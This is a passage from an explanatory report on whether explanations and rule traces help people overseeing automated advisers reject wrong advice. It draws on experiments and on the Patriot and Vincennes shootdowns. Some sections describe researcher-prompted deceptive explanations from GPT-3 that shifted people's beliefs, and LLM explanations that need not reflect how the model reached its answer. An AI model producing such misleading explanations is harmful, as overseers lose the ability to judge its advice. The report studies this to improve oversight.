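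Leaving out the hazard questions was fair to the first group, but those were the questions on which the extra information could help. Including them would mainly have shown that people can answer questions about things they can see. The study could not test oversight either way, because the robot made no recommendations for participants to reject. Boyce and colleagues describe the work, which had 15 people in each group, as better suited to be a pilot study.

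Their participants also said which parts of the display they had used or found useful. In the second group, 11 named the zones. In the third group, three named the zones, 12 named the icon for current resources, and nobody named the forecast or the uncertainty. People seem to have relied on the simplest part of the display when it contained more.

Selkowitz and colleagues later tested a redesigned display for the same robot, with participants who also watched for threats. The robot's program ranks competing aims, such as saving time and saving resources, rather than following a chain of if-then rules, and the display showed which aim had most influenced the robot's current action. According to the 2018 review of the Army's work, participants were better at understanding the robot's actions and predicting its future state when the display showed its plan, reasons and forecast than when it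 showed only the plan and reasons. The review mentions no significant gain from adding the reasons alone, which are the part of the display most like a trace, or from adding information about uncertainty. Participants again had no recommendations to accept or reject.

### Ships that avoid collisions by themselves

Work on autonomous ships extends this research to professional navigators. An autonomous ship must decide when to turn for other vessels, and the navigator supervising it must judge whether the turn is right. The international collision regulations set out which vessel should give way, so the navigator can compare an explanation with rules they know.

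Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, drew on observations and interviews with 11 navigators to identify what information they need, and on workshops with five more to design displays. The displays added layers of information about the system's reasoning to realistic traffic situations. These layers came from the design process and do not appear to be output from a working rule engine. In an experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

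Navigators may have performed the task better because they understood the planned turn sooner, because they were better at noticing a wrong one, or both. Quicker understanding is useful on a busy bridge, but oversight requires noticing wrong turns. Suppose the system has missed a small fishing boat. Its display might show clearly that it will turn to starboard to pass behind a tanker. A navigator would understand the manoeuvre at once but could still overlook the boat, because nothing on the display would show that the system had missed it.

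### What the reviews count

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including the two plan-recommendation experiments and early reports on RoboLeader. In general, showing an agent's reasoning improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse. Workload and response time did not seem to change. Results for trust and usability conflicted. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while another study found that trust rose with the reasoning but not with the uncertainty.

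Only three of the five studies measured how accurately people accepted and rejected recommendations, and one of those combined correct acceptances and correct rejections in a single score. The review also counts only one study as measuring situation awareness, although the full report on RoboLeader contains the situation awareness questions described above. Reviewers can miss such measures when a conference paper leaves them out.

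Van de Merwe's thesis includes a systematic review of 17 experimental studies. It too found that transparency tended to help people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, without adding to their mental workload. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how closely the display combined the explanation with the operator's other information. Some of the studies, like the one with the squad robot, involved only monitoring, so they cannot show whether people reject bad advice. The two reviews probably do not confirm each other independently, since they cover the same small field, in which a few groups have done much of the research.

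Both reviews treat "performance" as a single outcome, so a reader interested in oversight must check each study to see whether people accepted more good advice or rejected more bad advice.

The experiments disagree on whether transparency has drawbacks. The 2018 review cites work by Helldin and colleagues on a program that classifies targets. Showing operators the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the classification led to more correct decisions, but operators took longer and reported more workload. That trade-off may be worse for the air-defence operator with four minutes to decide than for the students supervising the convoy.

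### A conversation about drone alerts

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of explanation. Their 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, checked alerts from a program that uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks on drones. Other programs estimated which measurements had influenced each classification and how different measurements would change it. One group received no explanation, one explored these results on a dashboard, and one asked a language model about them. None of the explanations was a rule trace, but the language model put technical output into ordinary prose, as it might do with a trace.

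All participants judged the same 20 alerts. The program had classified 14 of them correctly and six wrongly. Participants recorded a decision before and after using the display. If each decision was either to accept or to reject the program's verdict, the equation from the insulin experiment gives the number of wrong verdicts people accepted. The third and fourth rows of the table come from that calculation.

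| Average per person | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts accepted, of 20 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Correct decisions, of 20 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Right verdicts accepted, of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Kept a correct first answer when the verdict was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, but only because they accepted more of the correct verdicts. People who used the dashboard accepted as many wrong verdicts as people who had no explanation, and people who talked to the language model accepted slightly more. Accepting all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have produced 14 correct decisions, and the people who talked to the language model did almost no better than that.

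The last row looks worse for explanations than the row above it because it counts overreliance more strictly. People with the dashboard abandoned correct first answers more often than people without an explanation. They could still accept the same number of wrong verdicts overall if the dashboard also led some of them to reject wrong verdicts they had first accepted. The difference in the last row is large, but the reported test statistic (38.26) is about four times what would normally be expected from these averages and the spread of the scores with 57 people, so the p-value should be read with some caution.

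Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data behind it. They had also chosen the alerts so that the program's stated confidence did not predict whether its verdict was right, with high confidence in some wrong verdicts and low confidence in some right ones. This forced people to engage with the explanations, but it also removed a cue that is usually somewhat informative. In the visual reasoning experiment described earlier, people recovered from errors most often when they saw the system's probabilities. The usefulness of a level 3 display will depend on whether its uncertainty figures are trustworthy.

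### Students, short sessions and frequent errors

The participants in the first RoboLeader experiment came from a university and its local community, were 21 years old on average, and had an hour and a half of training. Wright and colleagues note that inexperience and heavy workload both encourage people to trust automation too much, so experienced crews might have accepted fewer wrong suggestions in all three groups. However, the planners who repeated Weasel's omission were experienced. Researchers can also recruit professionals, as van de Merwe did with navigators.

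The experimenters also dismissed three people who fell asleep. This is normal practice in a laboratory, but a convoy commander on a long night drive may also fall asleep, and the published error rates do not account for that risk.

Participants were under less time pressure than the setting suggests. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they decided. They usually took about eight seconds, but nothing on the road changed while they thought. The drone alerts were about attacks that had already ended. Neither experiment shows how many errors people would catch if the convoy kept moving or the attack were still under way.

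The most important difference from real work may be how often the advice was wrong. RoboLeader's advice was wrong in a third of cases, and the drone alerts were wrong in 30%. Neither experiment varied the error rate, so they cannot show what happens when errors are rare. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research finding that consistently reliable systems encourage complacency. An operator who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row may stop reading the reasons before the first wrong suggestion appears.

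Even if operators stayed equally alert, an explanation would be worth less when errors are rare. Suppose people accept and reject 1,000 suggestions at the rates in the first RoboLeader experiment. If a third of the suggestions are wrong, adding the reason prevents about 117 wrongful acceptances and causes about 14 more wrongful rejections. If only 1% are wrong, it prevents between three and four wrongful acceptances and causes about 21 more wrongful rejections. The rise in wrongful rejections was not statistically significant in the experiment, so it may not be real. If it is, the explanation is worth having at the 1% error rate only when accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

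Testing how well operators catch rare errors takes a long time. To give one operator 20 wrong suggestions at an error rate of 1%, an experimenter would need 2,000 suggestions, which would take about 167 hours at RoboLeader's pace of 12 an hour. It would be more practical to plant one or two errors in the routine exercises of many crews and pool the results. This could show how many errors crews catch on average, though experimenters would learn little about any one operator.

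## Experiments with empty, partial and false explanations

RoboLeader's messages gave the actual reason for each suggestion, even when the fog had since lifted. In other experiments, researchers made the explanations defective to see whether people would notice and whether it would change their decisions. Some explanations had no content, and some left out part of the reasoning. Others gave false reasons for correct advice or plausible reasons for wrong advice.

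None of these experiments used a rule engine. In most of them, a researcher or a language model wrote the explanations, and the system closest to a rule-based one was a music recommender built from decision trees. The results are still relevant to rule traces, because even a trace that faithfully reports the system's reasoning can be nearly empty, incomplete, or based on a wrong rule or fact.

### Explanations with no content

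*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) is based on an older experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. Eiband and colleagues call such explanations "placebic".

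To see whether such explanations also work when they come from a computer, they asked 30 people with an IT background to use a mock-up of a nutrition app. Each person planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and wanted to avoid it if that did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations, and another saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the app's level of certainty.

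| Number of people out of ten | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Considered the explanations' scope and content just right | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Most people who received the placebic explanations apparently did not notice, or did not mind, that the explanations contained no information about the algorithm. Eight of the ten felt they understood it.

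The effect on decisions is less certain. With groups of ten, a gap as large as 0 to 4 would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The salad was also not clearly a wrong choice. The placebic text about lunch was not quite empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This promise was relevant because the mother wanted to avoid salad only if doing so made little difference, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. A stricter test would have given the group without explanations the same promise and left out only the reason.

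Poor explanations can also lower people's trust in a system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect its reasoning, than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification study, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Participants could judge the songs and images for themselves, which may be why they were harder to persuade than the nutrition app's users.

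A rule-based system can produce an explanation that is faithful but empty. If a display reads "Northern road recommended because Rule 3 applied", a commander who can't see Rule 3 learns nothing but may feel better informed. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones, which give no useful information, as well as with none. If operators who see the full trace catch no more errors than operators who see only the rule number, they are not using its content.

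### Leaving out part of the reasoning

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. Soundness here means faithfulness, and completeness means how much of the system an explanation describes, not whether it includes what an operator needs.

Seventeen people, none of them computer scientists, each listened to up to eight songs that a program had picked for them, and after each song they said why they thought it had been picked. The program chose artists based on the habits of 15 listeners with similar tastes. It then used 100 decision trees, learned from listening data, to vote on each song. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each path through it is an if-then rule, such as "if the song is loud and fast, then predict that this listener will like it".

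The researchers made explanations less sound by describing a simpler model in place of the real one, either a single tree or, at the extreme, a tree with only one question. They made them less complete by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out the program's certainty and a flowchart of the whole process.

People given sound and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding. The four people given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest. A MYCIN trace is also sound but incomplete, since each step is accurate but the overall plan is missing. Because the group was so small, the result only suggests a possible problem with such traces.

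People in the two groups with the soundest explanations looked at the flowchart only about half as often as people with the simplest explanations. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations of individual songs drew attention away from it. But one of those two groups never received the flowchart, which could account for the whole difference.

Participants could not tell which defect their explanations had. They rated soundness (accuracy) and completeness separately on a 21-point scale, and the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. People given unsound explanations and people given incomplete ones both rated them as slightly more sound than complete. The one-question explanations did arouse suspicion. The three lowest trust scores came from people who had received them, one of whom couldn't understand why the explanation kept returning to loudness. The sound but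 incomplete explanations earned more trust, even though their readers understood the program poorly. This is bad for oversight because nothing prompts the overseer to look for what is missing.

Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. One person had read the list several times and still asked whether the program used the lyrics. An air-defence operator with the same habit would assume that the system had used the aircraft's position even when none of its rules mention position. The operator would then be even less likely to notice the missing corridor exception, because they would believe that the program had already accounted for it.

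The study measured understanding and not decisions, so it can't show how many wrong recommendations people would have accepted because of an omission.

### False reasons for right advice

For *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles and a mock-up of ChatGPT to help solve them. Its answer was right for 13 puzzles, but the researchers paired six of these right answers with false explanations. In one puzzle, the student had to pick the word that did not belong. The right answer was "flowers", because the other words were names of flowers, but the explanation described the other words as colours.

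Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when right advice came with a false explanation than when it came with a correct one (p < 0.001). Their confidence in their answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.086). Cabitza and colleagues infer from this that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading, but did not ask them directly.

The fall in accuracy suggests instead that some students doubted the false explanations. A student who believed the explanation would have kept the recommended answer, which was correct. Students who got the puzzle wrong had chosen a different answer, and doubt about the explanation is an obvious reason to do so. But the six puzzles with false explanations may also have been harder. Every student saw the same explanation with the same puzzle, so the experiment can't separate the two possibilities.

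Other evidence on whether people notice flawed explanations is mixed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which most people did not immediately doubt a correct decision when its explanation was flawed, but tried to reconcile the two. They would then make the right decision but learn something false, which can do harm later. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises two experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. In one, the explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. In the other, on architectural styles, people who had seen wrong explanations also did worse when they later worked alone. An overseer who had learned from wrong explanations would be less able to catch the system's next error.

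A rule-based system can also be right for a wrong reason. Suppose the convoy adviser closes the ford because of 60 mm of rain, but the commander finds out that the gauge is broken and no rain fell. The ford is flooded anyway, because a dam upstream has released water. If the commander concluded from the false line in the trace that the ford was open, a truck would be driven into the flood. The false line shows that the program had no good grounds for its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be right, so the commander needs a report on the ford itself.

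### Plausible reasons for wrong advice

Cabitza's group had earlier used the term "white-box paradox" for the opposite case, in which a convincing explanation leads someone to accept wrong advice. In *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists read 20 electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. Both groups then read a written explanation and could change their minds. The AI was simulated, and its diagnosis was right in 70% of cases. A cardiologist wrote the explanations, 40% of which were wrong or not fully relevant to the case.

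The readers also rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was. They rated correct explanations slightly higher than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.399). Even this small difference may reflect how clear the cases were rather than an ability to recognise wrong explanations, because all five simple cases had correct explanations, while eight of the 15 harder cases had wrong ones.

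The evidence for the paradox itself is weak. Readers who thought more highly of the explanations changed more wrong diagnoses to right ones (correlation 0.52, p = 0.025). They also tended to change more right diagnoses to wrong ones, as the paradox predicts, but this correlation was lower (0.39) and not significant (p = 0.077). Everyone saw the explanations, so we can't tell how often the AI's diagnosis alone would have misled people. Only six diagnoses were wrong, so at least two of the eight wrong explanations accompanied right diagnoses, which mixes the paradox with the effect in the puzzle experiment.

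*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 589 participants. They rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the AI's label, "true" or "false". Others also saw reasons that GPT-3, a language model, had written to support the label. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

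| Effect of deceptive feedback on belief, in points | Wrong label | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

For both kinds of headline, the explanation increased the harm done by the wrong label by more than 40%. This is better evidence for the white-box paradox than the electrocardiogram results, because some participants saw the wrong label without an explanation. However, the experiment measured belief in news headlines, and nobody had to act on the advice.

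Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. One would expect this partly because of the scale: if someone already rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who claimed to know more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading deceptive explanations.

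The researchers also separated the deceptive explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the label would follow if the stated reasons were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that people can notice bad logic, and they recommend teaching this skill. But belief in true headlines, where lower belief means the deception worked better, was also 0.31 points lower with invalid explanations, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.13). If this difference is real, invalid explanations made people more likely to answer "false" in general and no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

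Checking a rule trace for bad logic would do little to protect the reader, because the logic is normally valid even when a fact or a rule is wrong.

Explanations not designed to deceive can also make people accept more advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice stayed close to 40%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI who read text explanations switched to wrong advice (73.3%) almost as often as to right advice (76.7%).

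### Showing the evidence

A designer can also show operators the material behind a recommendation and let them judge it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people who checked eight factual claims. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could click to read the two documents it had used. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty.

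| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not significantly change how often people used either right or wrong verdicts. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 1.0 in all three groups, so people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well with and without reasons.

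Warren and colleagues credit the documents for this. Participants cited them as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened one. In earlier experiments where the evidence was behind links to other websites, 10% to 28% of people followed the links. But every group in this experiment had the documents, so the results don't show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without them. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because participants could choose "do more research" without having to do the research.

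People who received reasons were much less likely to open all the documents. This did no measurable harm here, but it means that people can rely on an explanation instead of reading the evidence that would expose its errors. Some participants used both the explanations and the documents, and one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. The documents could also mislead people. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

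For the convoy adviser, the evidence behind "60 mm of rain" would be the gauge's readings through the day. A commander who saw that the figure had not changed since midnight, although the rain had stopped and started several times, would suspect the gauge. If the gauge had failed in a less obvious way, the readings would look normal, because the commander would be seeing the same faulty data the program used. A separate source, such as a photograph of the ford, would help more, as messages from command did in the RoboLeader experiment.

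### When a language model writes the explanation

MYCIN filled in fixed English templates, so its wording always matched the rule. A language model can turn a trace into more natural prose, but the prose may no longer match the trace. In the air-defence example, the aircraft was friendly and its identification equipment was broken. The trace lists no reply to the identification signal, a speed of 450 knots, a descent towards the base, and a classification of hostile with a certainty of 0.8. A model might rewrite this as "The aircraft is ignoring identification requests and diving at the base, so it is attacking." "Ignoring" implies that the crew received the signal, which makes an operator less likely to think of failed equipment. "Diving" exaggerates the descent, and the rewrite omits the certainty of 0.8.

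Because the original trace still exists, someone can check the prose against it. A program could confirm that every number in the trace also appears in the text, though it might miss the change from "no reply" to "ignoring". A simpler safeguard is to print the matching line of the trace under each sentence so that the operator can compare them.

If the language model supplies the reasoning itself, no such record exists, and the model's text can't be assumed to serve as one. Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same headline twice and had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". It produced reasons both times, but the researchers had already chosen the verdict, so the reasons could not be a record of how the model had reached it. Warren and colleagues similarly instructed their model to explain a verdict it had already given, and then edited some of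 the explanations. Both experiments measured how people responded to such text but did not test whether it matched the model's processing.

One way to test this is to change a fact the text cites and ask again. Suppose a language model recommends the northern road and cites the 60 mm of rain as its reason for avoiding the ford. The commander changes the figure to zero. With the rule-based adviser, Rule 1 would no longer apply and the recommendation would disappear. If the language model still recommends the northern road but now cites the ford's muddy banks, the rain probably did not decide its first answer, and checking the gauge would have wasted the commander's time.

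## Accident reports and military use

Wrong decisions in these experiments had no serious consequences, but during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot classifies each track by comparing it with criteria its developers programmed, so it is closer to a rule-based adviser than most of the systems in the experiments. The published accounts don't mention a rule trace on the crews' screens, but they show what information the crews lacked and whether a trace would have supplied it.

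### A Tornado classified as a missile

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun its descent while returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew believed they were the target.

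The system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft normally answer automatically. The developers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

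The track did not reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) interrogation before the crew fired. But the lack of a reply was already one of the system's criteria, so this check gave no independent evidence.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and could interrogate aircraft only in the encrypted Mode 4. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though the Tornado might not have answered in either mode if its IFF had lost power.

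According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) reports less than a minute and says the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), a US Army psychologist, gives less than ten seconds in the review *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, but may have been counting only part of the decision. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which includes the missile's flight. The board's figure is probably the most reliable, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and US witnesses.

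If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed dangerous to a crew that thought a missile was heading for them. They also had little chance to consult others, since their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. The crew had followed their rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence.

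### An F/A-18 and a false track

After the Tornado incident, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

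US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different sequence. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also identified it as a missile. These reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to give an order to fire, but in both the operators believed they were tracking a missile.

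The crews were right to become more confident only if the reports were independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a track being a missile start at 1 to 10, and that a battery is 20 times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the odds to 2 to 1, and a second, independent report would raise them to 40 to 1. But if both batteries make the same mistake in the same circumstances, the odds stay near 2 to 1 after the second report. Two batteries that use the same type of radar and software can easily share a mistake, and comparing their traces would only show that they agreed.

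According to Hawley, the officer also needed to know what the system would do next. A trace shows how the system classified a track, but not that switching a launcher to ready will make it fire. Christoffersen and Woods recommended giving users this kind of information about what a machine is about to do.

### Which gaps a trace would have had

The table applies the six gaps from the analysis of MYCIN's rules to the two shootdowns, using Hawley's account of the second.

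| What a trace can leave out | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a rule | Yes: the criteria covered missiles from all over the world | Not known |
| Order of the steps | No sign that it mattered | No sign that it mattered |
| Purpose of a condition | Partly: a missing IFF reply cannot tell a missile from an aircraft with a fault | Not known |
| Meaning of a certainty figure | Not known | Not known |
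| Whether the inputs are right | Partly: there was no reply, but because of a fault | Yes: the missile track was false |
| Rules that nobody wrote | Yes: no rule protected a friendly aircraft that did not reply | Not known |

A trace for the Tornado might have read: "Descending towards this battery. Speed and altitude within limits for an anti-radiation missile. No reply to IFF. Classified as an anti-radiation missile." This wording is invented, but nothing in the inquiry suggests that any line would have been false. A crew could have read it in ten seconds and would probably have become more certain that they were under attack.

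Three other facts would have given the operators reasons to hesitate. The criteria also fitted aircraft descending to Ali Al Salem, nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and a change of flight path could change the classification. The first is the kind of design record that Clancey came to prefer to a justification, the second concerns the state of the equipment, and the third is a forecast. A record of the rules that the system applied would not normally include any of them.

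Even with these facts, the crew would have had at most a minute to act on them. They could have asked the neighbouring battery about friendly aircraft or waited a few more seconds to see whether the track levelled off. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. That picture had to come from outside the system, as command's messages did in the RoboLeader simulation.

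### Crews trained to trust the software

The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than recognising threats specific to Iraq or spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), for 12 years the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

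The Army already knew from operational tests that Patriot could misclassify tracks, Hawley writes in his 2007 review, but the information had not reached operator training or procedures. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement.

The missing information was about how the system performed across many cases, which makes this a different problem from an incomplete trace. A warning about known misclassifications would have helped with every track. It would have been most useful before the war, when crews had time to practise acting on it.

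Hawley describes the result as automation bias, but he blames it mostly on earlier decisions by developers, trainers and commanders. The operators did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had a position to defend. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software and recommended giving them more control.

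The board described a largely automatic system as suitable for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). If the system had detected every missile but mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms and nine true ones. To keep false alarms to two, it could have misclassified only about one sortie in 20,000. An operator who knew these figures would treat any single alarm more cautiously than a crew expecting a mass attack.

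More human control can also delay the response to an attack. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

The Army later taught trainees to query the system to confirm or refute its classification of a track, which is the closest Patriot training has come to using a trace. But in 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met unfamiliar situations. He gives no error rates for crews with and without the new training, so we can't tell whether querying helped.

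### What the shootdowns cannot prove

The Tornado inquiry lists eight contributory factors. It can conclude with some confidence that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, because the system would then not have classified the aircraft as a missile. It can't conclude the same about a better display, because nobody can repeat the events with a different one. The evidence is also incomplete, and the Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents.

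Two accidents also cannot show how well Patriot crews told right classifications from wrong ones. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The crews engaged all nine real missiles, so the share of right advice they accepted (H in the first section) was 100%. The share of wrong advice they accepted (F) depends on how many other false classifications they rejected. If they rejected none, F was also 100%, and they were not distinguishing right from wrong at all. If they rejected 98, F was 2%. Accident inquiries start from a wrong acceptance, and no one opens an inquiry when an operator rejects a false alarm.

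The cases show that a trace can be faithful and still support a fatal mistake, since every line of the invented trace above fits the board's findings. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, or whether traces would have prevented other accidents.

### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft and displays sensor data, but the crew must identify each aircraft's type. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. His review is included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

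The captain received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, but it was climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, though it isn't clear that they reached this conclusion independently. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

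The crew had also labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not transmitting it. The code probably came from another aircraft, since the operator had left the equipment set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and had received warnings about an attack, so the crew had reasons to expect a hostile aircraft, and people who expect an attack can misread a correct number.

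Crowe doubted that the altitude mistake was decisive. The captain had less than five minutes, the aircraft was heading towards his ship from an airfield that the military used, and nobody on board had answered the ship's warnings. Crowe thought these facts would probably have led to the same decision anyway. He had a stake in this conclusion, because he had publicly described the airliner as diving before the investigation found otherwise. The correct altitude was available and the crew still misread it, so accurate data did not prevent the mistake. If Crowe was right, reading the altitude correctly would not have saved the airliner either.

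How the data were displayed may also have mattered. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the ship's large display, and called for more work on designing displays for rapid decisions. With such a label, the crew would not have to compare two altitude readings during a battle.

A rule trace might have been even more useful here than in the Patriot cases. A program that checked the condition "descending towards the ship" against the ship's own data would have found it false and, like the critiquing systems described earlier, could have warned the crew that their report conflicted with the radar. But someone would have had to notice the warning within 20 to 30 seconds and believe it over four colleagues.

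### Equipment failures that nobody passed on

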